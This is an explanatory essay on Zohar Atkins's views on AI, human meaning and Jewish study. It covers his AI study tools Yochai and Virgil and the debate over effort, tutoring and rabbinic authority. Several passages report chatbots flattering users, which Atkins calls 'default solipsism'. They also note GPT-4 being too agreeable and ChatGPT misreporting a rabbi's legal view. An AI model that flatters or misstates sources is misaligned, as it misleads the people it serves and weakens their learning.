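# Zohar Atkins on AI, human meaning and the future of work and vocation

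## Who Zohar Atkins is and what he has written about AI

Zohar Atkins is a rabbi, philosopher and poet who writes about religion, education and artificial intelligence, and builds AI tools for reading Jewish and classical texts. His newsletter, *What Is Called Thinking?*, takes its name from a lecture course by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. His company, Lightning, runs an online library of classic books and, since June 2026, an AI study partner for Jewish texts. His concern is with large language models, systems like ChatGPT and Claude that are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

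Atkins thinks such systems can draw more people into serious study, and he has a business that depends on their doing so. This interest is relevant context for his view, but not a reason to dismiss it.

### Training and career

Plough's contributor page, *Zohar Atkins*, lists a doctorate in theology from Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar, and rabbinic ordination (*semikha*) from the Jewish Theological Seminary. It also lists two books, *An Ethical and Theological Appropriation of Heidegger's Critique of Modernity* (2018) and the poetry collection *Nineveh* (2019). Atkins later founded a technology company, although Heidegger, the subject of his scholarship, was deeply suspicious of modern technology.

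Much of his work since Oxford has taken place outside universities. Plough lists him as a fellow of the Shalom Hartman Institute of North America, a centre for Jewish thought, and as the founder of Etz Hasadeh, which he subtitled "A Center for Existential Torah". His weekly Torah commentary is also called Etz Hasadeh, according to the biography in Words That Matter's *Zohar Atkins*, a newsletter issue for which he chose the readings. The biography also lists a Hiett Prize, which honours work in the humanities, and a fellowship from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for ambitious projects.

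The Jewish thought podcast 18Forty interviewed him about the place of rationalist philosophy in Judaism. 18Forty's *Zohar Atkins Between Philosophy and Torah* presents him as a pluralist who takes seriously the rabbinic saying that the Torah has seventy faces, meaning that one text can have many sound readings. The hosts also describe him as an advocate of doing as well as thinking. His pluralism is compatible with software that offers each reader a different way into the same passage.

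Atkins founded Lightning in 2022. *Zohar Atkins*, a short biography in Sapir, a Jewish journal of ideas, calls the company a "digital-first learning community", and Words That Matter calls it an ed tech company; neither mentions AI. By September 2026 it was an AI education platform, according to the journalist Judah Ari Gross, who interviewed Atkins for the news site eJewishPhilanthropy. Gross (2026) reports in *With new venture Yochai, Rabbi Zohar Atkins hopes AI can make studying Torah 'delightful'* that Lightning opened the Great Library of Alexandria in 2025, with more than 4,000 classic texts and an AI companion called Virgil. Yochai, the Jewish study partner, followed in June 2026. Atkins named it after Shimon bar Yochai, a second-century sage who spent twelve years studying Torah in a cave, and told Gross it helped that the name contains the letters "AI".

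### The newsletter's title and Heidegger's two kinds of thinking

Heidegger gave the lectures *Was heißt Denken?* at Freiburg in 1951 and 1952, when he returned to teaching after a six-year ban for his involvement with Nazism. The title can mean both "what do we call thinking?" and "what calls on us to think?" He told his students that the most thought-provoking thing about their time was that people were still not thinking. He meant that most of what passes for thinking is something narrower, not that the physicists and planners of 1951 weren't using their minds.

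Heidegger distinguished calculative thinking from the broader kind he called meditative, which some translators call reflective. Calculative thinking starts from a purpose and works out how to reach it by predicting, comparing and looking for the efficient course. Meditative thinking dwells on what something means without seeking a result. Heidegger's example of the calculating attitude was a power station on the Rhine, whose builders saw the river as a supply of water pressure. He feared that people would come to regard calculation as the only kind of thinking, though he did not think it mistaken.

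Other writers have carried this contrast over to AI, and disagree about where it leads. *The Ethical Significance of Gelassenheit in Martin Heidegger* (2026), an article in the journal *Studia Heideggeriana*, is pessimistic. It argues that recommendation engines, surveillance systems and predictive analytics all fit the logic Heidegger warned about, and that the deepest danger, more than bias or opacity, is that people's own way of dealing with the world may become narrowly calculative. (*Gelassenheit*, "releasement", is Heidegger's word for a calm readiness to use technical things without letting them rule one's life.) Law & Liberty's *ChatGPT and the Promise of Authenticity* is more hopeful. It raises the possibility that language models might renew real thinking, and suggests that Heidegger would have allowed for such a renewal.

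None of the titles or subtitles of Atkins's essays on AI refers to Heidegger or to the two kinds of thinking, so they give no grounds for attributing one of these positions to him, though his doctorate and his newsletter's name might suggest one. The public language of his company, Lightning, is closer to the hopeful reading. In a first-person statement on its website, the company speaks of "tools capable of reviving the very habits of inquiry and judgment" that once shaped civic life, and predicts that technology will return philosophy to its original place. A strict Heideggerian would ask how a tool, which is a means to an end, could revive a kind of thinking that has no end in view.

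### What he has published on AI

Atkins was discussing AI in public by late 2023. The podcast directory Chartable dates his conversation with Rohit Krishnan, an investor who wrote *Building God*, to 15 November 2023. Their topics included AI, creativity, techno-optimism and "p-zombies", hypothetical beings in philosophy that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. An episode with another investor, Trae Stephens, followed two weeks later and covered what makes a good quest and why optimism is rational.

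The essays come mostly from 2025. Atkins listed twelve posts in *What Is Called Thinking?* between May and December 2025. Half of them appear from their titles to have nothing to do with AI, including a defence of revelation addressed to the comedian Ricky Gervais, a defence of the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, and a guide to Maimonides's principles of faith. The following posts touch on AI or his AI library.

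- "The Signature and the Shadow" (20 May 2025) has the subtitle "From the Turing Test to the Picasso Test". In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
- "Theology, Duolingo, Vibe Coding, Friendship" (27 May 2025) is the twelfth in a series that Atkins numbers as "boxes". Vibe coding means making software by describing to a language model what one wants.
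- "Announcing Aristotle in Your Pocket" (29 July 2025) carries the subtitle "A New Way to Read the Classics". A colleague who helped to build Virgil used the same phrase as a title: *A new way to read the classics* describes a "lightning mode" in which the reader goes through a book sentence by sentence with the AI companion at hand. The announcement therefore very probably concerned the Great Library.
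- "The Republic of the Mind" (16 October 2025) has the subtitle "Free Societies Depend on Liberal Arts Education". Neither line mentions AI, but the theme connects directly with the library, which Atkins told Gross he meant as a way to "democratize liberal arts education".
- "A Vector Database 2,000 years in the making" (25 November 2025) has as its subtitle the question "What if Oral Torah were written for LLMs?" LLM is short for large language model. A vector database stores each passage of text as a list of numbers, placed so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and a program can then find relevant material even where the wording differs.
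- "What's Your Theology of AI?" (2 December 2025) is, in its subtitle, "A Challenge to Jewish Educators".

The first of these may not be by Atkins. His archive lists it without an author, noting only that it appeared on Second Voice, a separate newsletter on philosophy, AI and the future of learning. Reletter's *Second Voice*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists the newsletter's writers as Atkins, Eric Lavin (a former teacher and consultant who now builds and invests in companies), Alix Wiesser and an account called "Second Voice". Any of them could have written the essay.

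The same account is listed as his co-author on "Sorrowful Wisdom: Ecclesiastes Contra the Philosophers" (2 July 2025). The account is in the publication's name, so it probably stands for one of the newsletter's human writers or marks a piece that ran in both newsletters. The name could also refer to Virgil, which the newsletter's writers say they are building and call "a 'second voice,' for the intellectually curious". In that case Atkins would have credited a machine as his co-author, but the byline alone is not enough to tell.

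In 2026 the group continued writing about AI at Second Voice. Reletter lists five of that year's essays without individual bylines, so they can be attributed to Atkins's circle but not to him personally. Two are clearly about AI. "A Book is a Bundle of 'Skills'" opens with a writer who has made hundreds of files of instructions for AI agents, including one on how to get from a disagreement about Jewish law to one about the meaning of religious life. "The Water on Elijah's Hands" responds to "Origins of Trust", a text by the AI alignment company Softmax. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the essay's subtitle, the Torah favours forming a system's character over inspecting its behaviour, and "then asks for more".

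The other three begin further from the subject. "What Must Survive a Document?" starts with a painting that the National Gallery of Art in Washington stopped attributing to Rembrandt in 1984. "Who Owns the Incense?" starts with experts who refuse to disclose a technique because someone might use it for evil, and whose competitors fail to reproduce it. "Ontology: Preparing the World to Be Seen" starts with the doctoral thesis of Alex Karp, who later ran the software company Palantir.

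None of these titles from 2025 and 2026 mentions work, jobs or vocation (work understood as a calling that gives a life direction, paid or not). Atkins (2024) comes closest in *Ibn Paquda, Kevin Kelly, Google, Purim, Tzimtzum*, a post of 21 March 2024 subtitled "On Being the Best vs Being the Only". He starts from the Shema, the prayer that declares God to be one, and follows the medieval philosopher Bahya ibn Paquda, who found three affirmations in it: that God exists, stands in relationship with us, and is in all that is. Atkins then turns to a maxim of the technology writer Kevin Kelly, "Don't be the best, be the only", which he calls wonderful.

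The maxim might help a person whose job a machine does better, because a machine can overtake whoever is best at something, but someone who is the only one of a kind has no rival. This is an inference, and AI is not among the topics in the post's title. Atkins's direct statements about AI concern learning, so applying them to paid work is also the reader's inference.

### The vocabulary of Jewish study

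Atkins's claims about learning draw on Torah study, the reading and discussion of the Hebrew Bible and the rabbinic literature built on it. Unlike most education, Torah study is a religious duty in Judaism, so a Jew who has finished school and needs no further knowledge to earn a living is still obliged to study.

The Oral Torah is the rabbinic teaching that Jews at first passed on by word of mouth. An essay on AI and Torah study in the newspaper Jewish Vues recounts that students learned it through listening, repetition and constant review, and that a scholar was above all a living library. Under Roman rule, after the Jews had lost their sovereignty in Judea, the sages wrote this teaching down. According to *How to Prompt a Civilization*, an essay from a personal newsletter, the Mishnah came first, in 63 sections called tractates, and forms the earliest layer of the Talmud, where later rabbis'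 arguments surround it. Jewish Vues regards the move to writing as a far greater technological disruption to Torah study than AI. The comparison matters to both sides of the argument over Atkins's tools because the tradition survived the change, though its teachers had feared for what students would lose.

Gross says Yochai can answer questions about halacha, or Jewish religious law, such as whether worshippers need to wear socks to synagogue and whether a person may eat while praying.

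A *chavruta* is a study partner with whom one reads a text aloud and argues over it, without aiming for agreement. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan loses his partner Resh Lakish and receives as a replacement a learned man who backs up everything he says. Yohanan despairs. He complains that Resh Lakish used to raise twenty-four objections to each statement, that he had to find twenty-four answers, and that this made the law clear. Atkins calls Yochai a chavruta, which invites comparison with that demanding standard.

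A *d'var Torah*, literally "a word of Torah", is a short talk or essay that interprets a passage, often for a congregation or at a family table. Non-scholars give them too, and for many Jews, preparing one is their main experience of writing about a text.

*Lishmah* means "for its own sake". Rabbis use the word for study with no further purpose, such as earning a fee, gaining a reputation or settling a practical question. They recognized that people rarely begin that way. In a well-known Talmudic saying, they advise people to study even from other motives, because doing so leads to study for its own sake.

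Language models can now do part of nearly everything this vocabulary describes. They can find the passage, set out both sides of a dispute and answer the question about socks. They could also write the d'var Torah, though Atkins has built Yochai to help its users write their own. He has mainly addressed what this means for study, but it also raises the wider question of what is left for people to do, and why they should do it, if machines can read, write and reason well.

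## Atkins's case that AI can widen human study and thought

Atkins expects that language models will bring more people into serious study and that those people will go on to study with one another. In spring 2026 The CJN, a Canadian Jewish news organization, summarized his position as expecting a renaissance in Jewish learning. That September he told Gross that Yochai is "the beginning of study, not the end". He argued that learning is one of the great drivers of human flourishing but has a barrier to entry, which AI can lower by fitting study to each learner, and that people are social enough to pass on what they find.

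### From flourishing to study

Atkins sees learning as closer to a religious practice than to collecting facts. His colleague Bobby George posted a letter by Atkins on Lightning's website, beside *The Republic of the Mind*. In it, Atkins writes that Jews begin each day with a blessing of thanks for the obligation to study, and he calls learning "active soul-craft". A language model already holds more facts than any student will, so people would have little reason to study if the only purpose were to collect facts.

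It also narrows the first premise. In *The Limits of Rationality* (Hanson, Cham and colleagues, 2024), a written exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI investor James Cham, Atkins wrote that skill at calculus is ancillary to a meaningful life. He added that many of the people who keep the world going by study, prayer and kindness know nothing of Kant. So he can't think that just any learning makes people flourish, or that reading all 4,000 books in Lightning's library would necessarily make someone better off.

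Language is the most obvious barrier. English readers had no comprehensive translation of the *Kli Yakar*, an early seventeenth-century Torah commentary, until February 2026. eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah* describes how Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, produced one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 drafted the English, and Rabbi Francis Nataf checked it line by line. The translation took about six months, compared with an estimated eighteen for a human translator.

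Translation helps less when a reader lacks the background. The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning* (2026) observes that a page of Talmud can remain opaque even with the English beside it, and that people in a class hold back questions for fear of seeming ignorant. Nobody needs to feel that embarrassment when asking a machine. Aish, a Jewish educational organization, gives a similar reason for its "AI rabbi", saying that some users would rather ask a computer anonymously.

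A good teacher deals with such difficulties by starting from what the student knows and cares about, but most people don't have a good teacher. Atkins thinks AI can do some of this for everybody, for instance by pointing one reader to the structure and language of a passage and another to its spirituality. His argument is strongest for people who live far from any class or can't follow the one nearby, because without AI they would usually have no study partner.

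The claim that people will share what they learn is the least supported. Atkins told Gross he doesn't think anybody will give up classes or friends and "just use the AI". Many people do want to tell someone when they have found something, and a d'var Torah is meant to be shared. But in 2024 he described his contemporaries as bored and isolated, and inclined to turn to social media for relief from both. If he was right, their sociability did little to protect them from social media, which was also supposed to provide company. It isn't obvious why it would protect people any better from relying on a study partner that is available at any hour.

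### Liberal education and free societies

Atkins makes the argument in civic terms in his essay "The Republic of the Mind", which first appeared in a publication of the software company Palantir. He holds that a free society needs citizens who can think for themselves, and that the American founders staked their country on spreading books and ideas that had belonged to aristocrats. His examples include Benjamin Franklin's subscription library, which served tradesmen and apprentices, Abraham Lincoln teaching himself Euclid, and the GI Bill, which sent millions of people to study.

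He thinks this inheritance has broken down. Students read less and understand less, the public has lost trust in universities, and short videos have shattered attention. People still hunger for meaning, in his view, and take the hunger to astrology and influencers. More access won't repair this, since people already have more of it than ever and a PDF leaves them alone with the text. They need orientation, and something to wrestle with. Atkins therefore rejects both the fear that AI will replace thinkers and the hope that it will make culture effortless. "The struggle is the point", he writes, and AI restores it when people use it well. (Many critics of AI study tools begin from the same sentence and reach the opposite verdict.)

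Lincoln is an awkward example for Atkins. Lincoln had the book but no tutor, and people admire the story mostly because he got through it on his own. Franklin's library supports the argument better because it grew out of a club that met every week to debate, so its readers had people to discuss the books with.

Getting people to want to read is a harder problem. Atkins repeats Mark Twain's quip that a classic is a book everyone wants to have read and nobody wants to read. An AI guide helps a reader who has already opened Augustine. Atkins told Gross that he is only trying to make study easier for those who want to do it, not to convince people to study. That is a much smaller ambition than restoring the civic life of a country that has stopped reading.

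Atkins's company also publishes the essay as its own statement, *Our Manifesto*. The essay advertises the library as well as defending liberal education, and it gives no figures for the decline it describes.

### Oral Torah as a vector database

In November 2025 Atkins compared the Oral Torah to a vector database. Speakers at a panel discussion reported in First Things' *AI and Jewish Mysticism* drew a similar comparison between the Jewish way of parsing texts and the architecture of machines that learn from huge libraries. How far Atkins's comparison holds depends on how a vector database works.

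The list of numbers that stands for a passage is its vector. Cham gave the gist of how a model arrives at one in the 2024 exchange: it looks at the contexts in which words and ideas turn up, and converts those contexts into coordinates in a space of many dimensions. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector too. The program then looks for the stored vectors that point in most nearly the same direction, usually by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

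$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A cosine near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. Suppose the model used only two numbers, one for how far a text concerns damage to property and one for how far it concerns the Sabbath. A question about a dog that killed a neighbour's sheep on a Saturday might be (6, 2), a passage about an ox that gores (9, 1), and a rule about Sabbath lamps (1, 8). The cosine between the question and the ox passage is (6×9 + 2×1) / (√40 × √82), or about 0.98. For the lamp rule it is about 0.43. The program therefore returns the ox passage, although the user never mentioned an ox. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning. A language model then reads the returned passages and writes an answer from them.

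Rabbinic thought does work partly like this. The rabbis group cases by the principle they share, and a scholar who hears about a bicycle left across a pavement will think of the Talmud's discussion of a pit dug in a public place. The Mishnah also preserves rejected opinions, which later students can find.

But the rabbis also connect passages that have almost nothing in common in meaning. They derive the rule that a man can betroth a woman with money from the verb "take", which the Torah uses both for taking a wife and for Abraham's purchase of a burial field. A search by meaning would be unlikely to bring those verses together, though a word search might. Closeness in meaning also doesn't indicate which ruling has authority. When the school of Hillel permits something and the school of Shammai forbids it, the two rulings are close together in the database because they concern the same subject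 in nearly the same words, but in practice Jews almost always follow Hillel.

Vector search also makes more ordinary mistakes. Elicit's *Build a Search Engine, Not a Vector DB* draws on experience building such a tool at the payments company Stripe, and warns that vector search misses relevant documents and returns irrelevant ones, which then mislead the language model. A scholar would notice that a passage was irrelevant, but beginners, the people Atkins most hopes to bring in, often wouldn't.

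### What AI leaves to people

In December 2025 Atkins challenged Jewish educators to say what their theology of AI was. His own clearest theological remarks on AI date from the exchange with Hanson and colleagues, where he warned against unwarranted certainty. He wrote that some people may feel they have finally found a God-like being in AI, but he thought that looking for omniscience in a machine meant giving up the harder human task of dwelling "poetically on this earth". He suggested thinking of AI as an oracle and asking how useful its pronouncements are. He is nearer to the hopeful reading of Heidegger, from whom he borrowed the poet Hölderlin's line that a saving power grows where the danger is. He added that AI could be such a power only if people recognized the danger.

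Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* quotes a related warning from Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a gathering place for Jews in the tech sector. He says people who ascribe a soul to AI risk turning a tool into an idol.

Atkins argued more broadly in 2024 that reason is only a tool, which people can use to reach their goals but not to work out why those goals should be theirs. He compared even a superintelligent system to a wand that needs a wizard. In his view, people need a "why" that comes before reason, and they learn it from the example of others who already live with meaning and purpose. He didn't expect AI to affect any of this directly. He said that electricity had not changed human emotions and that stronger AI would not change the desire to sing and dance.

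Hanson doubted that electricity had left emotions unchanged, and pointed out that AI systems were already producing songs and dance videos, which he expected to affect people's desire to sing and dance. Cham objected that language models aren't specialists in reason, because they distil a huge amount of human communication, much of it more persuasive than rigorous. In early medical tests, GPT-4 had shown a consistently better bedside manner, though it was sometimes too agreeable.

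These objections seriously weaken Atkins's argument. He had assigned reason to machines and reserved purpose for people, but a warm, persuasive machine can influence people's purposes too. He partly accepted this, writing in his closing remarks that AI may be "a more compelling sophist than philosopher". He can still argue that a model which influences what a person cares about does not do the caring for them.

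He made a similar argument about art. He wrote that reason alone can't create great art because it has no point of view, and he cited the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer for the idea that understanding requires some prior bias. Cham's objection applies here too, since a model trained on human writing has taken in many points of view, though it is less clear that it has one of its own. Atkins may not have written the "Picasso test" essay, so the software he has built is better evidence of his views on authorship.

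### Yochai and Virgil

Yochai asks the user a series of questions that lead towards a d'var Torah but will not write one, so the user still has to find something to say. Atkins told Gross that it is "more like a co-pilot than a pure outsourcing device". Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman, who directs a programme on science and Judaism, makes a similar distinction. He told eJewishPhilanthropy that a talk will be bad if the speaker has AI write it and reads it out verbatim, but may be more accurate if the speaker uses AI to research it.

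Yochai draws on more than 1,000 bilingual texts, most of them from Sefaria, and users can ask about a text as they read it. It also makes study sheets for classes and lectures, and people can add it to a WhatsApp group. Those features suit Atkins's belief that study is social, because they bring Yochai into conversations people are already having. He is also letting outside developers build Torah applications with it.

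Questions of halacha fit his account less well. Yochai answers them directly, so someone who wonders about socks in synagogue can read the answer and study no further. This is easy to defend, since Jews have always asked rabbis short practical questions and nobody expects each one to become a lesson. But anyone who defends it this way has to give up the claim that Yochai is only the start of study.

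Other organizations have been warier. Michael Kellman, Sefaria's chief product officer, recoiled from a "Maimonides bot" that answered questions about contemporary issues. Aish tells users of its AI rabbi to consult a qualified human for real-life decisions. The Orthodox Union, which released an AI study app in March 2026, says people shouldn't rely on it for practical halacha. In a talk reported by Jewish Insider, Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University wondered what purpose releasing it served in that case.

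Virgil comes closer to Atkins's ideal. Bobby George announced it in *Alexandria, a New Way to Read the Classics*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and credited its teaching method to Atkins. A reader can stop at any sentence to ask Virgil for context, questions or counter-arguments. The software keeps track of what has interested the reader, and readers can send passages to friends. Lightning Studios' *The Great Library of Alexandria* offers the books free to everyone.

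On the launch site Product Hunt, Atkins wrote that he and his colleagues had modelled Virgil on the professors they admired. George offers a grander model in *A new way to read the classics*, where he imagines Aristotle teaching the young Alexander and quotes Steve Jobs's hope that a student might one day ask Aristotle a question and get an answer. "The Republic of the Mind" gives the more modest example of a fourteen-year-old and an eighty-year-old retiree reading the same passage of Augustine, with Virgil guiding each of them differently.

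Atkins's case rests on people who are studying a text and have a question that nobody nearby can answer. One early user wrote under the Hacker News announcement that a conversation about Byron's *Don Juan* had turned into one about the history of psychological realism. Another, who was acting in Shakespeare at the time, wanted to know how Virgil would handle Gloucester's more obscure lines in *King Lear*.

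### The "Talmudic AI"

A guide that adapts to each reader may simply agree with them. Atkins raised this problem in June 2026, when he told Jewish Insider that many people are probably very happy for a chatbot to tell them they are absolutely right. He called this "default solipsism". As a remedy, he proposed a "Talmudic AI" that would offer a counter-argument or several perspectives "off the bat". He also wondered whether developers could build Jewish virtues such as debate and humility into how a chatbot deals with people.

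Suppose a user writes that Jonah was right to run away from his mission to Nineveh. A flattering model would praise the reading and add reasons for it. A Talmudic one might grant the best part of the reading, then cite a verse against it and a commentator who disagreed, and ask the user to answer them. Virgil already gives counter-arguments to readers who ask for them. The proposal would make them the default. This would help because people are less likely to ask for an objection the more they need one.

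A model instructed to disagree may object to sound readings as well as bad ones, and users who notice will learn to ignore its objections. Resh Lakish, by contrast, raised his twenty-four objections because he thought Rabbi Yohanan might be wrong. On practical questions, users may not want several perspectives at all, and some people already complain that Aish's AI rabbi doesn't always give a decisive answer. Atkins also wants Yochai to make study delightful, but some people don't enjoy being contradicted.

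### The first three months of Yochai

Gross reports that over 10,000 people from 38 countries visited Yochai between its launch in June and mid-September 2026. That is a respectable start, though Sefaria has more than a million users a month. Visitors used Yochai in English, Hebrew, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian, which gives some support to the claim that AI can lower the language barrier.

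However, a visit can be a single question about socks. The count doesn't distinguish one-time visitors from people who study every evening, or newcomers from rabbis preparing a class. It also doesn't show whether anyone went on to join a class, find a human chavruta or teach a friend, as Atkins predicts they will. To find out, Lightning would have to follow a group of beginners for some months and compare them with similar people who had only the texts and a translation.

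## Whether the effort of study and writing can be shared with a machine

Atkins and most of his critics agree that study should be hard, but they disagree about how much of the work a person can hand to a machine before the study loses its point. The answer depends on what the effort is for. One view is that effort teaches students to read and argue for themselves. Another is that the effort is itself a religious act, valuable even if the student forgets everything. When the work is a sermon, critics also say that the congregation deserves to hear from another person.

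Writers on the subject often treat these claims as one, but they imply different requirements for a machine. For example, a tool that withholds the answer may protect a student's skills and still offend someone who thinks God asked for the toil.

### Toil as a religious duty

The Hebrew word for this toil is *ameilut*. In Leviticus 26:3 God promises blessings to those who follow His laws and observe His commandments. The rabbis assumed the two phrases mean different things. Since the second already covers keeping the commandments, they took the first to mean toiling in Torah.

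In *Ameilut in the Age of AI*, an essay for the online journal The Lehrhaus, Max Hollander asks what becomes of this duty when a machine supplies information instantly. He retells a story about the Vilna Gaon, the eighteenth-century Lithuanian scholar. Angels offered the Gaon the secrets of the Torah, but he refused because he wanted only what he could learn through toil. His refusal makes sense only if study has a purpose beyond possessing information.

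eJewishPhilanthropy presents Hollander as Atkins's opposite, and this is only half right. Hollander thinks some limits on AI are necessary, but he doesn't want to reject it outright. He looks for kinds of toil that would survive even if an implant could put the whole Talmud into a person's head.

Some of that toil is physical. Rabbi Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century authority, disapproved of rich students who had built a revolving bookstand, because a student who gets up to fetch a book will remember having looked for it. Hollander adds that Jewish law requires the blessing over Torah study for reading or writing Torah, but not for silent thought. He also cites an experiment at Florida State University in which people recalled events from their own lives better when they resumed the posture they had been in at the time. That is weak support, since recalling an event from one's life is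 very different from understanding a page of Talmud.

Hollander's other two suggestions are stronger. Rabbi Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading Orthodox thinker of the twentieth century, drew on a legend that angels teach children the Torah in the womb and the children forget it at birth. A person who studies is therefore recovering something of their own, and the hard part is being honest about who they are. The other form of toil is the search for *hiddush*, a new insight. A machine may produce thousands of ideas in the time a person needs for one, but Hollander denies that the machine's ideas are better by any objective measure.

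Atkins could accept nearly all of this. A study partner that asks how a verse relates to the reader's own life might even prompt the honesty Hollander wants. The conflict is sharper for those who think the toil lies in long hours working through difficult Aramaic, because any tool that shortens those hours removes some of the toil. Jewish Vues' *Talmud Torah in the Age of AI* comes close to this position, calling effort, argument and the bond with a teacher the essence of Torah study, though it accepts using AI to find sources, summarize topics and explain historical background.

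The same essay contains the best evidence against treating all toil as sacred. The Mishnah warns that whoever forgets one thing they have learned is as if liable for their life. Rabbi Chaim of Volozhin, a pupil of the Vilna Gaon, held that this warning no longer applied once the Oral Torah was in writing, since a student who forgot a detail could look it up. Jews had thus given up an enormous amount of work, and Jewish Vues argues that study became richer for it. Anyone who calls toil the essence of study therefore has to specify which kind they mean. The most defensible answer is the work of understanding, which students still had to do with a written text but might not have to do with a language model.

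### Effort that forms the student

Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist and Talmud scholar, worries more about what students will be able to do. In Jewish Action's *How to Use AI (And How Not to Use It)* he compares language models to the navigation app Waze, whose users arrive on time but never learn the way. He thinks people who spent decades on hard texts before ChatGPT are probably fine, but a student who never struggles through the Tosafot, the medieval commentary printed beside the Talmud, misses the process that would have made the material his own.

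Koppel also has some evidence from Dicta, his AI group in Jerusalem, which built a tool that answered questions about halacha in plain language. Many users took the answer and never looked at the sources, so the next version finds the relevant passages and highlights the key lines but gives no conclusion. Koppel gives no figures and compared no groups, so this is only an observation. But it concerns rabbinic texts and people who chose to consult them, which makes it more relevant to Yochai than most classroom research.

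The controlled experiments come from mathematics and physics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Another used a guarded version, which had the correct solutions, advice from teachers and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. A control group practised without AI.

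During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and students with the guarded tutor 127 per cent higher. The researchers then took the AI away and set an exam. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and did not realize they had learned less. The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm, but did not leave students clearly better at working unaided. These results support Atkins's decision to make Yochai withhold the finished d'var Torah, but not his larger hope that such a tool deepens study.

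Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) give him more encouragement in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Each of 194 students in a Harvard physics course learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, and the researchers swapped the two formats between groups. The typical student gained more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class. The median time spent on the tutor's lesson was 49 minutes, compared with an hour in class. The result is more impressive because the tutor was compared with good teaching.

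The tutor succeeded partly because the course staff had given it worked solutions, which are hard to provide in religious study. Nobody can write one for the question of why Jonah fled. Both experiments also tested students soon afterwards, on questions with right answers. They therefore provide little evidence about whether somebody will still be reading Talmud in five years, or will read it with more insight, and none about whether God values the effort. The finding most likely to carry over to religious study is that people rely on an answer when a machine offers one, since Dicta saw the same thing with rabbinic sources.

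A closer test would give readers an unfamiliar passage some months after they began, without a machine, and have experienced teachers judge the questions they raised. But even that would measure only skill, and someone who studies for its own sake may learn slowly, enjoy it and not want to be tested.

### The other person in the room

Rocker (2026), in *Helping hand or bad tutor?*, recalls the sage Chananiah ben Teradyon's saying that when two Jews discuss Torah, the Divine Presence rests between them. A Haredi (strictly Orthodox) leader made the same point to The Forward, saying that every Jew has a spark from God and that the sparks connect when two Jews learn together, so replacing one of them with a machine is "sterile". No improvement in software could answer this objection, but it has force only for people who share his belief about souls.

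DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, opposes using AI to write sermons, but his argument does not depend on such a belief. He told Jewish Insider that people in religious communities would like at least one space in their lives where they are free of machines and can simply be with other humans.

My Jewish Learning's *Don’t Let AI Write Your Sermons* develops a similar position at length. It accepts the use of AI for research and concedes that machine-written sermons are already quite good, and might be better than the rabbi's own. Its objection is therefore stronger than Mitelman's prediction that such talks will be bad, which becomes less plausible with each new model. The essay compares the human sermon to the Torah scroll, an inefficient format that Jews came to treasure after everyone else had moved on to books. It also warns that the choice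 is hard to reverse, because a skill will decline if nobody practises it.

Its evidence about what congregants want is weaker. It cites the large majority of Americans who don't think AI should advise people about faith in God, but being advised by a chatbot is different from listening to a rabbi who used one to help draft a sermon.

Writing a sermon also takes time. *Is your rabbi's sermon written by AI?*, in Jewish News, mentions a rabbi who spends an hour on every minute of sermon. Rabbi Penner, in Jewish Action, would ask of any time-saver what it gives you more time to do, and he thinks a rabbi's value in 2026 lies in being with congregants. On that view, concern for human contact could be a reason to use the machine, if the rabbi spent the saved hours with people in hospital. *Is your rabbi's sermon written by AI?* replies that the weekly sermon forces rabbis to keep learning. That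 is a good reply, but it shifts the question from what the congregation deserves to what the work does for the rabbi.

### Who may give a ruling, and who may speak for Maimonides

Netanel Wiederblank's objection to letting AI resolve rabbinic debates concerns authority and has little to do with toil. In Yeshiva University's *Illuminating the Future* (2024), a collection of essays on AI, he imagines a system that beats all the university's rabbinical students in a blind test on new questions of Jewish law. He argues that following the system would still be wrong, even though it would seem reasonable.

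His reason is that a ruling doesn't exist until a qualified person issues it. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Eliezer disputes the purity of an oven with the other sages, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The sages overrule him because the Torah "is not in heaven" and the majority of scholars decides. If a heavenly voice can't settle the matter by being correct, a very accurate computer can't either.

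Wiederblank also has practical reasons. Earlier rabbis would sometimes say of a chicken whose kosher status was in doubt, "give the meat to a pauper." They meant that the law allowed leniency for someone who couldn't afford another bird, and a rabbi had to judge who that was. This argument is weaker than the one from authority, since a user can tell a chatbot about money troubles. Wiederblank grants that a machine could in theory learn to weigh such things.

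Even his colleagues disagree about the argument from authority. In the same collection, Joshua Waxman reports that Rabbi Hershel Schachter, a senior authority at the seminary, said a ruling need not come from a human intelligence. Schachter qualified this after students showed him that ChatGPT had misreported his view on a point of law. He still thought a program might be trustworthy if it made no such mistakes and was sensitive to circumstances.

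These objections don't apply to using AI to prepare a d'var Torah, because it is not a binding ruling. Wiederblank expects AI to help even those who issue rulings, by finding sources and arguments they have missed. In *Beyond the Hype*, Wiederblank (2026) also offers instructions that users can paste into their chatbots, so that the AI acts as a tutor on tasks they value and asks "are you sure" before doing such a task for them. Atkins would have few objections to these instructions.

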